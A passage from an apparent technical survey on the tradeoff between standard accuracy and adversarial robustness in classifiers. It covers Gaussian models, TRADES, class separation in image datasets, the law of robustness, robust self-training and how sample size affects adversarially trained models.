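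When examples vastly outnumber weights, adversarial training can reach any point on the curve if the training radius is chosen accordingly. With less data it does worse than the curve. Even so, when there are fewer examples than weights, training with a small or moderate ε gives lower standard error than ordinary training. At ten examples per weight, standard error hardly changes at first as ε increases, then rises quickly. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in images. In this model, it arises because adversarial training shrinks the weights, which suppresses noise when data are scarce and removes signal when they are plentiful.

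In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) derived similarly exact results for linear classifiers on data with several types of feature, and found that protecting the non-robust features during training helps.

### Gaussian classes of unequal size

Dobriban and colleagues studied two Gaussian classes with centres ±μ and the same spherical covariance. They proved that when the classes are equally common, the classifier with the lowest standard error also has the lowest robust error against an ℓ2 adversary. If one class is even slightly more common than the other, accuracy and robustness conflict.

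Suppose the noise has variance 1 and a share π of examples is positive. The best ordinary classifier measures how far x lies along the direction of μ and answers "positive" above the threshold

ln((1 − π)/π) / (2‖μ‖).

The most robust classifier has ‖μ‖ − ε in place of ‖μ‖. The adversary in effect moves the two centres closer together, which weakens the evidence in x, so the classifier should rely more on which class is more common.

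With ‖μ‖ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the threshold doubles from 0.69 to 1.39:

| Classifier | Standard error | Robust error | Positive examples missed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest standard error | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Lowest robust error | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |
| Always "negative" | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Overall standard error rises by only 2.5 points, but all of the lost accuracy is in the rarer class. The most robust classifier misses nearly two thirds of positive examples even when nobody attacks it.

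Thresholds between these two trace the entire tradeoff. Dobriban and colleagues showed that for any classifier, some threshold along μ does at least as well on both errors. The proof uses the fact that, of all regions with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least when an adversary extends it by ε in every direction. A deep network with unlimited data therefore has the same tradeoff here. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) likewise proves that linear classifiers are optimal for unequal classes under an ℓ∞ adversary.

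The effect can be more drastic with three classes arranged along a line. In one example from Dobriban and colleagues, the middle class makes up 30% of the data, yet a classifier that never predicts it is more robust than the most accurate classifier. As ε grows, the best robust classifier can change abruptly.

### Stretched classes and in-context learning

Accuracy and robustness can also conflict when the classes are balanced, if some features are noisier than others. The most accurate classifier gives feature i a weight of μᵢ/λᵢ, where μᵢ is the feature's mean for the positive class and λᵢ is its variance. Against an ℓ2 adversary, the best weight is μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ is zero without an adversary and grows with the adversary's radius.

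For example, let one feature have mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, and another mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The most accurate classifier relies mainly on the first, which is weak but very precise, and gives the two features weights of 30 and 2. Its standard error is 0.016%. An adversary with radius 1 can easily overwhelm such a small signal, so the robust error is almost 100%. The best robust weights are about 0.32 and 1.04, which give a standard error of 1.8% and a robust error of 15%. The precise feature corresponds to the averaged weak features in the earlier distribution.

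Kumano proved that this loss in accuracy carries over to linear transformers that learn new tasks from examples in their input. A sufficiently deep transformer, adversarially trained on unlimited tasks and given unlimited examples of a new one, ends up with exactly the robust weights. Its standard error exceeds the minimum by a fixed amount, which the formula for the weights determines. This gap is zero only if every direction that carries signal has the same variance. Ordinary training instead leaves robust error above its minimum by a fixed amount.

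Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class image tasks and tested them on classes they had not seen. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%, while standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. These networks had limited data, so the experiments cannot show how much of the loss in standard accuracy was unavoidable.

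### TRADES

If accuracy and robustness conflict, a developer needs a way to balance them. Standard adversarial training gives little control over that balance at a fixed radius, because its single loss mixes failures of accuracy with failures of robustness. TRADES, a method from Zhang and colleagues, splits robust error into standard error and boundary error (correct answers that the adversary can flip) and lets the developer set their relative weight.

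Their own example of a conflict is even simpler than the one with weak features. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates in stripes of width ε. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and has a standard error of 0%, but the adversary can move every input into a neighbouring stripe, so the classifier's boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a standard error of 50% and a boundary error of 0%. Its robust error is therefore 50%, half that of the accurate classifier. Here too, the adversary can move an input from one true class to the other.

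Neither error can be minimized directly with gradients, since each counts mistakes and changes in jumps. TRADES replaces them with smooth losses and minimizes the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ in U(x) of L(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term stands in for standard error and the second for boundary error. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two classes and suitable losses, an expression of this form bounds how far robust error exceeds the lowest possible standard error, and that for some distributions the bound is essentially exact. At each training step, an attack like PGD searches for the x′ that changes the prediction most. It starts from a slightly shifted copy of x, because at x the difference in predictions and its gradient are both zero.

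The weight 1/λ sets the compromise. In the stripes example, a very small weight leads to the accurate classifier and a very large one to the constant classifier. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues' results break down as follows:

| 1/λ | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.4 | 12.1% | 46.4% | 58.5% |
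| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

As the weight increases, each point of standard accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Going from 1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered standard accuracy by only 0.25 points.

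Unlike the exact curves for linear models, these figures describe one training method and one network, so a better method could improve both errors. TRADES did so with a larger network, reaching 88.6% standard and 49.1% robust accuracy at 1/λ = 1, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' method. Some of the standard accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 was therefore due to the training method rather than to any property of the images.

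## Image datasets where a classifier could be both accurate and robust

Accuracy and robustness conflict on the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed because the adversary can reverse most of the evidence about the label. Whether they also conflict on photographs depends partly on how far apart the classes are. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured those distances on four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They concluded that the tradeoff seen in practice comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

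### Distances between classes

The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single colour value. If any two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, the adversary cannot move them to the same point. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances for each dataset. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of the ImageNet classes.

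| Dataset | Usual radius ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is larger than 2ε, though only 50% larger on SVHN. The figures leave out some bad images. SVHN had one picture that appeared twice with different labels and one very noisy image, and Restricted ImageNet had three such pairs and two noisy images.

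### A classifier built from distances

Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart and a classifier chooses the class that contains the input nearest to x. An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. Moving it by ε changes each distance by at most ε, so its own class is then at most ε away and the others at least 2r − ε. The classifier is therefore right whenever ε is less than r, and its standard error and robust error are both zero. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attacked image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

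If each of the classifier's scores is the distance to a class divided by r, the scores also change gradually, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. When classes are separated, a function can therefore be smooth, accurate and robust.

However, building this classifier requires knowing every input that each class can contain. With only a training set, it becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the label of the closest training image.

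### What a separated sample implies

A sample can look well separated even when no accurate and robust classifier exists. One example is a sample of 50,000 points from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features and ε = 0.06. Each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1, so every two points almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of them. This is far more than the 0.12 that separation requires, yet any classifier with 99% standard accuracy on this distribution has at most 19% robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues point out that the full distribution is not separated, since Gaussian noise can take any value, but measuring distances in a sample would not reveal this.

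As a control, Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and again measured the distances between images with different labels. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distances fell to 0.125 between training images and 0.098 from test to training images, both still above the 0.062 threshold. The MNIST images also remained separated. No classifier can predict random labels on new images, so this separation cannot guarantee even standard accuracy. Yang and colleagues stressed that the smallest distances are larger with the true labels. But the average distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image with a different label was almost the same, at 0.479 with true labels and 0.475 with random ones.

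That average also indicates that a typical test image is far from all the training images, including those of its own class. With random labels, nine in ten neighbours have a different label, so 0.475 is close to the distance to the nearest training image, whatever its label. This distance is about 15 times ε.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks with access to the test images. The networks reached at least 99.9% standard and robust accuracy on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, so ordinary networks can represent a robust classifier for these images. This is only weak evidence about other images, because a large enough network can robustly fit any well-separated inputs, whatever their labels. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that about Nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for N such inputs in d dimensions.

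Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. They argue that close pairs with different labels, if they exist, are too rare to appear in the test sets. The measurements do rule out one simple explanation of the tradeoff, in which the adversary turns one image in the dataset into another with a different label.

A separate objection is that the classes may overlap. If an image could reasonably have two labels, even the best possible classifier is sometimes wrong, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives an upper limit on certified robust accuracy from this error. The limit for real images is uncertain because the Bayes error depends on the distribution of images and labels, which nobody knows exactly.

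Human vision is probably better evidence that robust classifiers exist, since people still read images correctly after perturbations that fool networks. It is not conclusive either, because nobody can compute gradients through a person, so nobody has tested human vision against an attack like PGD.

### When the classes overlap

Morris and colleagues reached a similarly hopeful conclusion without assuming that the classes are separated. They proved that the most robust decision boundary lies within a distance of order ε of the most accurate one, or of order √ε if the most accurate boundary has corners.

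In one dimension, suppose the region classified as positive ends at a boundary point. Moving that point outward slightly makes the classifier resist attacks on positive examples ε inside the boundary, but it no longer resists attacks on negative examples ε outside it. At the best robust boundary these effects balance, so the density of positives ε inside equals the density of negatives ε outside. Both densities change gradually, so at the boundary itself they differ only by an amount of order ε. Since that difference grows steadily with distance from the most accurate boundary, the robust boundary must lie within a constant times ε of the most accurate one.

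The full proof also covers robust boundaries that are not smooth. If a boundary strayed too far, cutting a ball out of one class's region there would lower the robust error, so the boundary could not have been the best one.

Assuming that the two densities cross at the boundary is almost the opposite of assuming that the classes are separated. For finite data, both densities must also stay above some positive level throughout the region, so any input could have either label. Boundaries with corners require about ε^(−1.5d) examples, and the sharper result for smooth boundaries requires slightly more than ε^(−2d). Morris and colleagues suspect that about ε^(−d) would be enough, which is roughly the number needed to have an example in every ball of radius ε. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 0.031, even ε^(−1.5d) has about 7,000 digits. The theorem therefore describes what is possible with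 practically unlimited data, far more than real training sets contain.

### Why trained networks fall short

If an accurate and robust classifier does exist for images, something must stop training from finding it. Yang and colleagues blamed two failures. Some methods do not make the network smooth enough around the data, and those that do generalize poorly. To measure smoothness, they searched around each test image for the largest ratio between a change in the network's output and the change in the input, and averaged the results. On CIFAR-10, with a 10-step PGD attack, they found:

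| Training method | Average slope | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426 | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 29 | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial training | 26 | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 28 | 85.0% | 88.3% | 43.7% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 13 | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

Smoothness is only part of the explanation, because the gradient penalty gives about the same slope as TRADES with weight 1 but only half the robust accuracy. For the more robust methods, the larger problem is the drop of more than 40 points between training and test images.

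Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With TRADES at weight 6, robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.1% to 63.2% on SVHN. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the robust generalization gap shrank from 50 points to 44, but only because the network did worse on the training images. Robust accuracy on test images fell from 43.5% to 43.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

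### Separated classes that need exponentially many examples

A robust classifier can exist but be impossible to learn from any realistic amount of data. Prach and Lampert (2024) proved this in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* by constructing an example. The first d − 1 coordinates of an input are each +1 or −1 at random, so they specify a corner of a cube. A fixed function φ assigns a label to every corner, and the last coordinate is that label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

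Ordinary classification is trivial because the sign of the last coordinate always gives the correct label. An adversary who can move the input by δ can set that coordinate to zero, and the classifier must then compute φ. The adversary cannot flip the other coordinates, because changing +1 to −1 takes a move of 2. The classes are therefore at least 2 apart, far more than robustness requires, and a classifier that computes φ has zero robust error.

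If φ is a random function, the training set contains no information about corners that do not appear in it. When d = 23, the cube has about 4.2 million corners, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of them. On average over the possible functions φ, no learner has a robust accuracy above 50.6%. This agrees with the worst-case theorems for finite VC dimension, because the class of all such functions has a VC dimension of 4.2 million.

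Prach and Lampert also proved an upper bound on the number of examples needed. If inputs have coordinates between 0 and 1 and some classifier is perfectly robust at ℓ∞ radius r, the nearest-neighbour rule reaches 99% robust accuracy at radius r/2 with about 37 × (1/r)^d examples, where d is the input dimension and 1/r is rounded up. For a distribution with the dimension and separation of CIFAR-10, r is 0.106 and the bound is 37 × 10^3072. Separation alone therefore guarantees very little at realistic sample sizes.

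Photographs seem to contain something like the fragile last coordinate. Prach and Lampert found directions in CIFAR-10 along which the images hardly vary, but from which a network can still classify unperturbed images well. A robust classifier cannot rely on these directions, because a small perturbation can overwhelm them. Prach and Lampert also tested networks designed so that the output never changes by more than the input does. These networks could fit the training images robustly and generalize well without robustness, but they did not do both at once.

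### How large the classifier must be

A classifier can also fail because it is too simple, however much data it has. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) had already made this point with nearly the same construction. If no fast algorithm can compute φ, or even guess its value much better than chance, then the only robust classifiers take exponential time to run. Most functions on the corners of a high-dimensional cube are like this. A cube with 100 coordinates has 2^100 corners, so writing down a typical φ takes about 2^100 bits.

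In a milder example from the same work, Nakkiran showed a tradeoff among linear classifiers. The example resembles the binary model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which rounding every coordinate undoes the attack. Suppose each of 10,000 coordinates agrees with the label 51% of the time. A classifier that adds them up is wrong about 2.3% of the time on unperturbed inputs, but almost every time against an adversary with ε = 0.5. A classifier that uses a single coordinate resists the attack but is wrong 49% of the time.

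For linear classifiers that add up some subset of the coordinates, Nakkiran proved that

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive constant γ. Nothing in the distribution forces this tradeoff, since the rounding classifier escapes it. Nakkiran suggested that the tradeoff seen with neural networks might likewise come from the restricted kinds of classifier in use. *How benign is benign overfitting?* gives a small illustration of this idea.

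The experiment in that paper (2020) compared three small networks with the nearest-neighbour rule on points arranged in blobs. The networks' boundaries were much simpler and passed closer to the data, and the networks were far less robust.

Li and colleagues proved a lower bound for neural networks. They placed a grid of K^(d−1) points in the unit cube, gave each point an arbitrary label, and moved it slightly up or down in the last coordinate according to its label. A flat boundary separates the two classes, and an efficient algorithm can learn it from a number of examples proportional to d. But the adversary can push every point back to the middle level, so a robust network has to reproduce the arbitrary labels of the original grid points.

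For networks of a given size to classify robustly under every labelling, their VC dimension must be at least of order K^(d−1), even if they may misclassify a small share of the points. The VC dimension of standard networks grows only polynomially with the number of weights, so the number of weights must be exponential in d. If the classes are a distance s apart, the lower bound on the number of weights is of order s^(−(d−1)/6). By this bound, some dataset with the dimension and separation of CIFAR-10 would need about 10^345 weights. Fitting 50,000 training images robustly takes only about 150 million weights, up to logarithmic factors.

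Real images may vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. If the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension k, Li and colleagues showed that a network of size roughly exponential in k is enough for robust classification, and that some datasets on such a surface need a network that large. They cite work that compresses MNIST to about 10 dimensions. But with k = 10 and the measured separation of MNIST, their lower bound is below one weight, so it doesn't rule out any network for that dataset.

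Li and colleagues conjecture that limited network size, rather than the training algorithm, explains low robust accuracy in practice. But their theorem concerns the worst labelling of a grid, and the labels of photographs are far from random. People recognize objects with a finite brain, which suggests that a robust classifier for images exists that is far smaller than the theorem requires.

### The law of robustness

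The lower bound of Bubeck and Sellke does not depend on a specially chosen labelling, but it does assume noisy labels. Let σ² be the variance of the noise. If a model with p parameters has an average squared training error of at most σ² − a, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

(a/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. The proof rests on the small chance that any one smooth function fits the noise. It requires the input distribution to satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function is close to its average on almost all inputs. To fit random labels of +1 and −1, a function must equal +1 on about half of the inputs and −1 on the rest, so it has to be far from its average on many of them.

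The bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost all far apart, so a model can place a smooth bump of the right height at each training input without the bumps overlapping. Storing n inputs of dimension d and their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. The construction works for any labels because the distances between inputs don't depend on the labels, which is also why randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images are still separated.

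Training a small network to imitate a large one does not avoid the bound unless the large network is exponentially large. The theorem also requires parameters of moderate size, because three-layer networks with enormous weights can violate the bound.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant dimension to be much lower and consider values between 15 and 150. The table gives √(nd/p) for several model sizes, leaving out constants, logarithms and the noise factor.

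| Parameters | d = 784 | d = 150 | d = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 12 | 3.9 |
| 200,000 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 million | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A Lipschitz constant near 1 requires 47 million parameters at the full dimension, 9 million at d = 150 and 900,000 at d = 15. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke think the law matches these results better than the classical rule of one parameter per example, but call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured robust accuracy on test images against an ℓ∞ adversary, while the law concerns training error and ℓ2 smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke also had to guess the noise level, which they took to be a couple of percent.

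The guess about dimension matters even more for ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, and concluded that robust models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to a billion. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension. With 14 million images, that gives 560 million parameters, which is within the range of those networks.

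The Lipschitz constant is also a worst-case measure. A function can fit noisy labels and still have an extremely small average squared slope if almost no inputs are near its steep parts. A large Lipschitz constant therefore does not imply that typical images have adversarial examples nearby. The version by von Berg and colleagues uses the average distance to the decision boundary, which is closer to what an attack exploits.

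Much of the bound's strength depends on isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a bound of order n^(1/d) for any distribution on a bounded region, which is only 1.01 for MNIST at its full dimension. They suggest that a smooth fit may need only a number of parameters proportional to n, without the factor d.

### From smooth fitting to robust test error

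Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between their law and robust error on new inputs a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, made a start on it for squared error. Let T be the training error on unperturbed inputs, L the Lipschitz constant and ε the adversary's radius. A perturbation changes the prediction by at most Lε, so the robust training error is at most (√T + Lε)². No predictor can have a test error below the noise variance σ², with or without an adversary. The robust generalization gap is therefore at least

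σ² − (√T + Lε)².

With σ² = 0.1, T = 0.01 and Lε = 0.1, the robust training error is at most 0.04 and the robust test error is at least 0.1, so the gap is at least 0.06. The guaranteed gap is larger for a smoother model, because smoothness lowers the robust training error but cannot reduce the test error below the noise level.

More and colleagues combined this with limits on how large the gap can be for smooth functions. Over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, they recovered the n^(1/d) bound. Over only those with low robust error, the bound also depended on the adversary's radius. This second bound is informative only if n^(−1/d) is small, which requires a number of examples exponential in d. For MNIST, n^(−1/d) is 0.99. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, and they note that this would change only with a further assumption such as isoperimetry. Their result therefore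 does not determine how large a network must be to have low robust error on new images.

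## When robust training raises standard error because data are limited

When examples are scarce, training on perturbed ones can keep a learner from finding an accurate and robust classifier, even where one exists. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) constructed a problem in which the best predictor is also robust and every perturbed example keeps its correct label. Like Schmidt and colleagues, they had seen an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fit its training images even under attack. It still misclassified more new, unperturbed images than an ordinary network did.

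### A linear example

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) works out the effect exactly for linear regression without noise. The example below adapts the paper's three-dimensional one, and "error" means average squared error.

Let y = x₁ + x₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The adversary may add (t, t, −t) to any input, with t between −1 and 1. This never changes y, so the true weights have zero standard error and zero robust error.

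The training set has one example, x = (0, 0, 1) with y = 1. Many weight vectors fit it, and the learner picks the shortest, which is (0, 0, 1). Adding a perturbed copy, (1, 1, 0), with its correct label, y = 1, forces the first two weights to sum to 1, so the shortest solution becomes (½, ½, 1). A copy moved only 1% of the way from x to (1, 1, 0) leads to the same weights.

The new weights are closer to the true ones, 0.71 away instead of 1, but they include a weight of ½ on x₂, which is unrelated to y. If the inputs are independent with mean zero, and x₁ and x₂ have variances λ₁ and λ₂, the standard error changes from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4. Adding the perturbed copy therefore raises standard error when λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 9, standard error rises from 1 to 2.5, while robust error, if the inputs are Gaussian, falls from about 3.6 to 2.5.

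For general true weights θ₁ and θ₂ with a positive sum, the condition is

λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂).

Raghunathan and colleagues also proved a formula for any number of dimensions and examples. Let v be the part of the true weights that the perturbed examples reveal, w the part that remains unknown, and Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs. Standard error falls by

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The first term is the benefit of the extra information and is never negative. The second can be negative because the shortest fit spreads the information from the training data over several weights, including ones that should be zero. In the example, the terms are 2.5 and −4, so standard error rises by 1.5.

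Training on perturbed examples cannot raise standard error if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the examples together determine every weight. Enough data satisfies the second condition and so removes the problem.

### The staircase

The same thing happens when fitting curves. Suppose y is x rounded down to a whole number, so its graph is a staircase. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, a few are slightly above a whole number, and the adversary can move an input along its step. The learner picks the smoothest curve that fits the data, meaning the one with the smallest total squared second derivative.

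If the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the smoothest fit is the straight line y = x. It is slightly wrong at an input such as 3.2 but exactly right at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which are not in the training data. A robust fit must be flat along each step in the training data, including the one that starts at 4. The smoothest way to continue from a flat step is a horizontal line, so the robust fit predicts 4 for every input beyond that step. Its squared errors at 5 to 9 are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. In one version of the problem, the ratio of the robust fit's standard error to the ordinary fit's grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps.

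In simulations of a noisy staircase, the robust fit had higher standard error than the standard fit when there were few examples. The gap closed as the training set grew to cover all the steps, and eventually the robust fit had the lower error. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the true function flat, robust training helped at every sample size, because forcing nearby predictions to agree averages out noise in the labels. So in these simulations, robust training hurts when the robust function is much more complicated than one that fits most of the data.

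### CIFAR-10 with fewer images

To test whether the staircase result also holds for images, the group trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1,250 images to all 50,000, with ℓ∞ radii from 1/255 to 4/255. The gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the number of images grew. With the full training set, the gap was 0.5 percentage points at 1/255 and 1.9 points at 2/255.

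The group extrapolated that more data would close the gap entirely. That is plausible at these small radii, but CIFAR-10 has no more labelled training images to test it with. If the gap first opens and then closes as data are added, the trend is compatible with the finding by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training helped with few images and hurt with many. Raghunathan and colleagues did notice that adversarial training could be slightly better with subsets of about 100 images.

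Unlike Tsipras and colleagues, they found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy on MNIST, most of all with few images. They attributed the drop in the earlier paper to incomplete training. With a different choice of random starting weights, the adversarially trained network converged faster and its standard accuracy did not fall.

### Robust self-training

Robust self-training uses an ordinary network to label unlabelled inputs, then trains robustly on them. In the linear model, this can remove the tradeoff. Among the weights that fit the labelled data and give predictions the adversary cannot change, the method selects those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the predictions of the ordinary fit.

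In the example with variances 1 and 9, the unlabelled inputs reveal that x₂ varies more than x₁, so a wrong weight on x₂ is costlier. The result is as follows:

| Fit | Weights | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3.6 |
| With the perturbed copy | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Robust self-training | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression this method never has a higher standard error than the ordinary fit, and that its robust error equals its standard error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs.

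The CIFAR-10 experiments used the 500,000 web images that Carmon and colleagues had collected. The figures for 8/255 come from a larger network than the others. All robust accuracies were measured against PGD attacks of at least 20 steps, which are weaker than AutoAttack.

| Radius | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Standard accuracy, robust self-training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, robust self-training |
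|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.6% | 94.2% | 95.6% | 85.6% | 88.7% |
| 2/255 | 94.6% | 92.7% | 95.2% | 77.9% | 83.5% |
| 8/255 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 91.8% | 45.8% | 58.5% |

At the two small radii, robust self-training was more accurate than ordinary training even on unperturbed images. Its advantage over adversarial training was about three times as large with small labelled sets as with large ones. At 8/255 it recovered a little over half of the lost standard accuracy. The comparison is somewhat generous, because ordinary self-training with the same web images reached 96.4%, which is 4.6 points higher than robust self-training at 8/255.

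### When more data widens the gap

The staircase gap closes as data accumulate, but in other settings the gap can grow first. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proved this for a very simple learner. The data follow the Gaussian model with a single feature, x = yμ + σg. The learner chooses a weight w between −1 and 1, and its loss on an example is −ywx.

Let u be the average of yx over the training examples. Ordinary training sets w to 1 if u is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Robust training minimizes −wu + ε|w|, so it does the same when |u| > ε and otherwise ignores the feature by setting w to 0.

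With very few examples, u is mostly noise and both learners do badly, so the gap between them is small. Ordinary training soon becomes reliable because it only needs the sign of u to be correct. Robust training also needs u to be above ε. If ε is just below μ, u falls below ε nearly half the time until its noise, σ/√n, is well below μ − ε. The gap therefore grows and later closes as the number of examples increases. If ε is larger than μ, the feature is too weak to be useful under attack and the gap never closes, as with the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues.

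According to *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, the gap grows at least until n reaches

2(σ/μ)² · log(1/(1 − ε/μ))

when ε is close to μ. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, that is about 18 examples for ε = 0.9 and 37 for ε = 0.99. The pattern is similar for features that take only two values, apart from small oscillations. With values of +1 and −1 and ε = 0.2, the gap kept growing when the feature's average for the positive class was 0.1 or 0.2, but opened and then closed when it was 0.5 or 0.7.

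A widening gap does not mean that the robust model itself gets worse, since the ordinary model may just be improving faster. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, made the stronger claim. They stated a theorem that, as examples are added, the robust model's loss on unperturbed data

- always falls if the adversary is weak;
- falls, rises and falls again if ε is slightly below μ;
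- eventually keeps rising if ε is at least μ.

The proof contains an error in the middle case, where u is between 0 and ε: its formula sets w to −1 instead of 0. If u = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the robust training loss is 0.7 at w = −1 and 0 at w = 0, so the formula gives the worst available weight. The same formula exactly doubles the gap in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*. This doesn't change where the gap grows or shrinks, but the formula considerably changes the robust model's own loss. The table uses μ = 1 and σ = 2, the values in the plots of Min and colleagues. The best possible loss is −1, and a model that ignores the feature has a loss of 0.

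| Examples | Ordinary training | ε = 0.9, published formula | ε = 0.9, correct minimum | ε = 1.5, published formula | ε = 1.5, correct minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.31 | −0.35 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −0.68 | −0.34 | −0.51 | 0.08 | −0.30 |
| 16 | −0.95 | −0.20 | −0.58 | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.38 | −0.69 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 400 | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.84 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

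With the correct minimum, more data always helps in this model when ε is below μ. When ε is above μ, more data helps very slightly at first and then hurts, because the learner more reliably detects that the feature is too weak and stops using it.

Min and colleagues also ran a simulation that does not depend on the formula, using a learner that places a threshold on the number line to minimize the number of robust errors, with μ = σ = 1. Beyond the first three examples, standard error fell steadily for ε up to 0.5, rose and then fell for ε between 0.7 and 1.0, and kept rising for ε above 1. So standard error does rise and then fall for some learners, though there is no proof of this. For a support vector machine, more data hurt at ε = 0.7, even though the adversary was weaker than the signal.

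They also proved that more data can steadily raise standard error in a model with N columns. Each column has a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ, and the boundary starts between them at height 0. If ε is above 2μ, the adversary can push a positive point below the negative one. To protect a point it has seen, the learner moves the boundary in that column past the other point, which it then misclassifies. The expected standard error after n examples is ½(1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ). For N = 10, it is 5% after one example and 33% after ten, and it approaches 50% as n grows. If ε is below 2μ, the standard error is always zero. The model is artificial because the classifier is perfect before it sees any data, so training can only make it worse.

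### Hard examples

Other researchers blame the way adversarial training treats hard examples, such as images close to a decision boundary. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines an image as hard if networks often misclassify it during training. An adversary makes these images much harder, and the network memorizes them.

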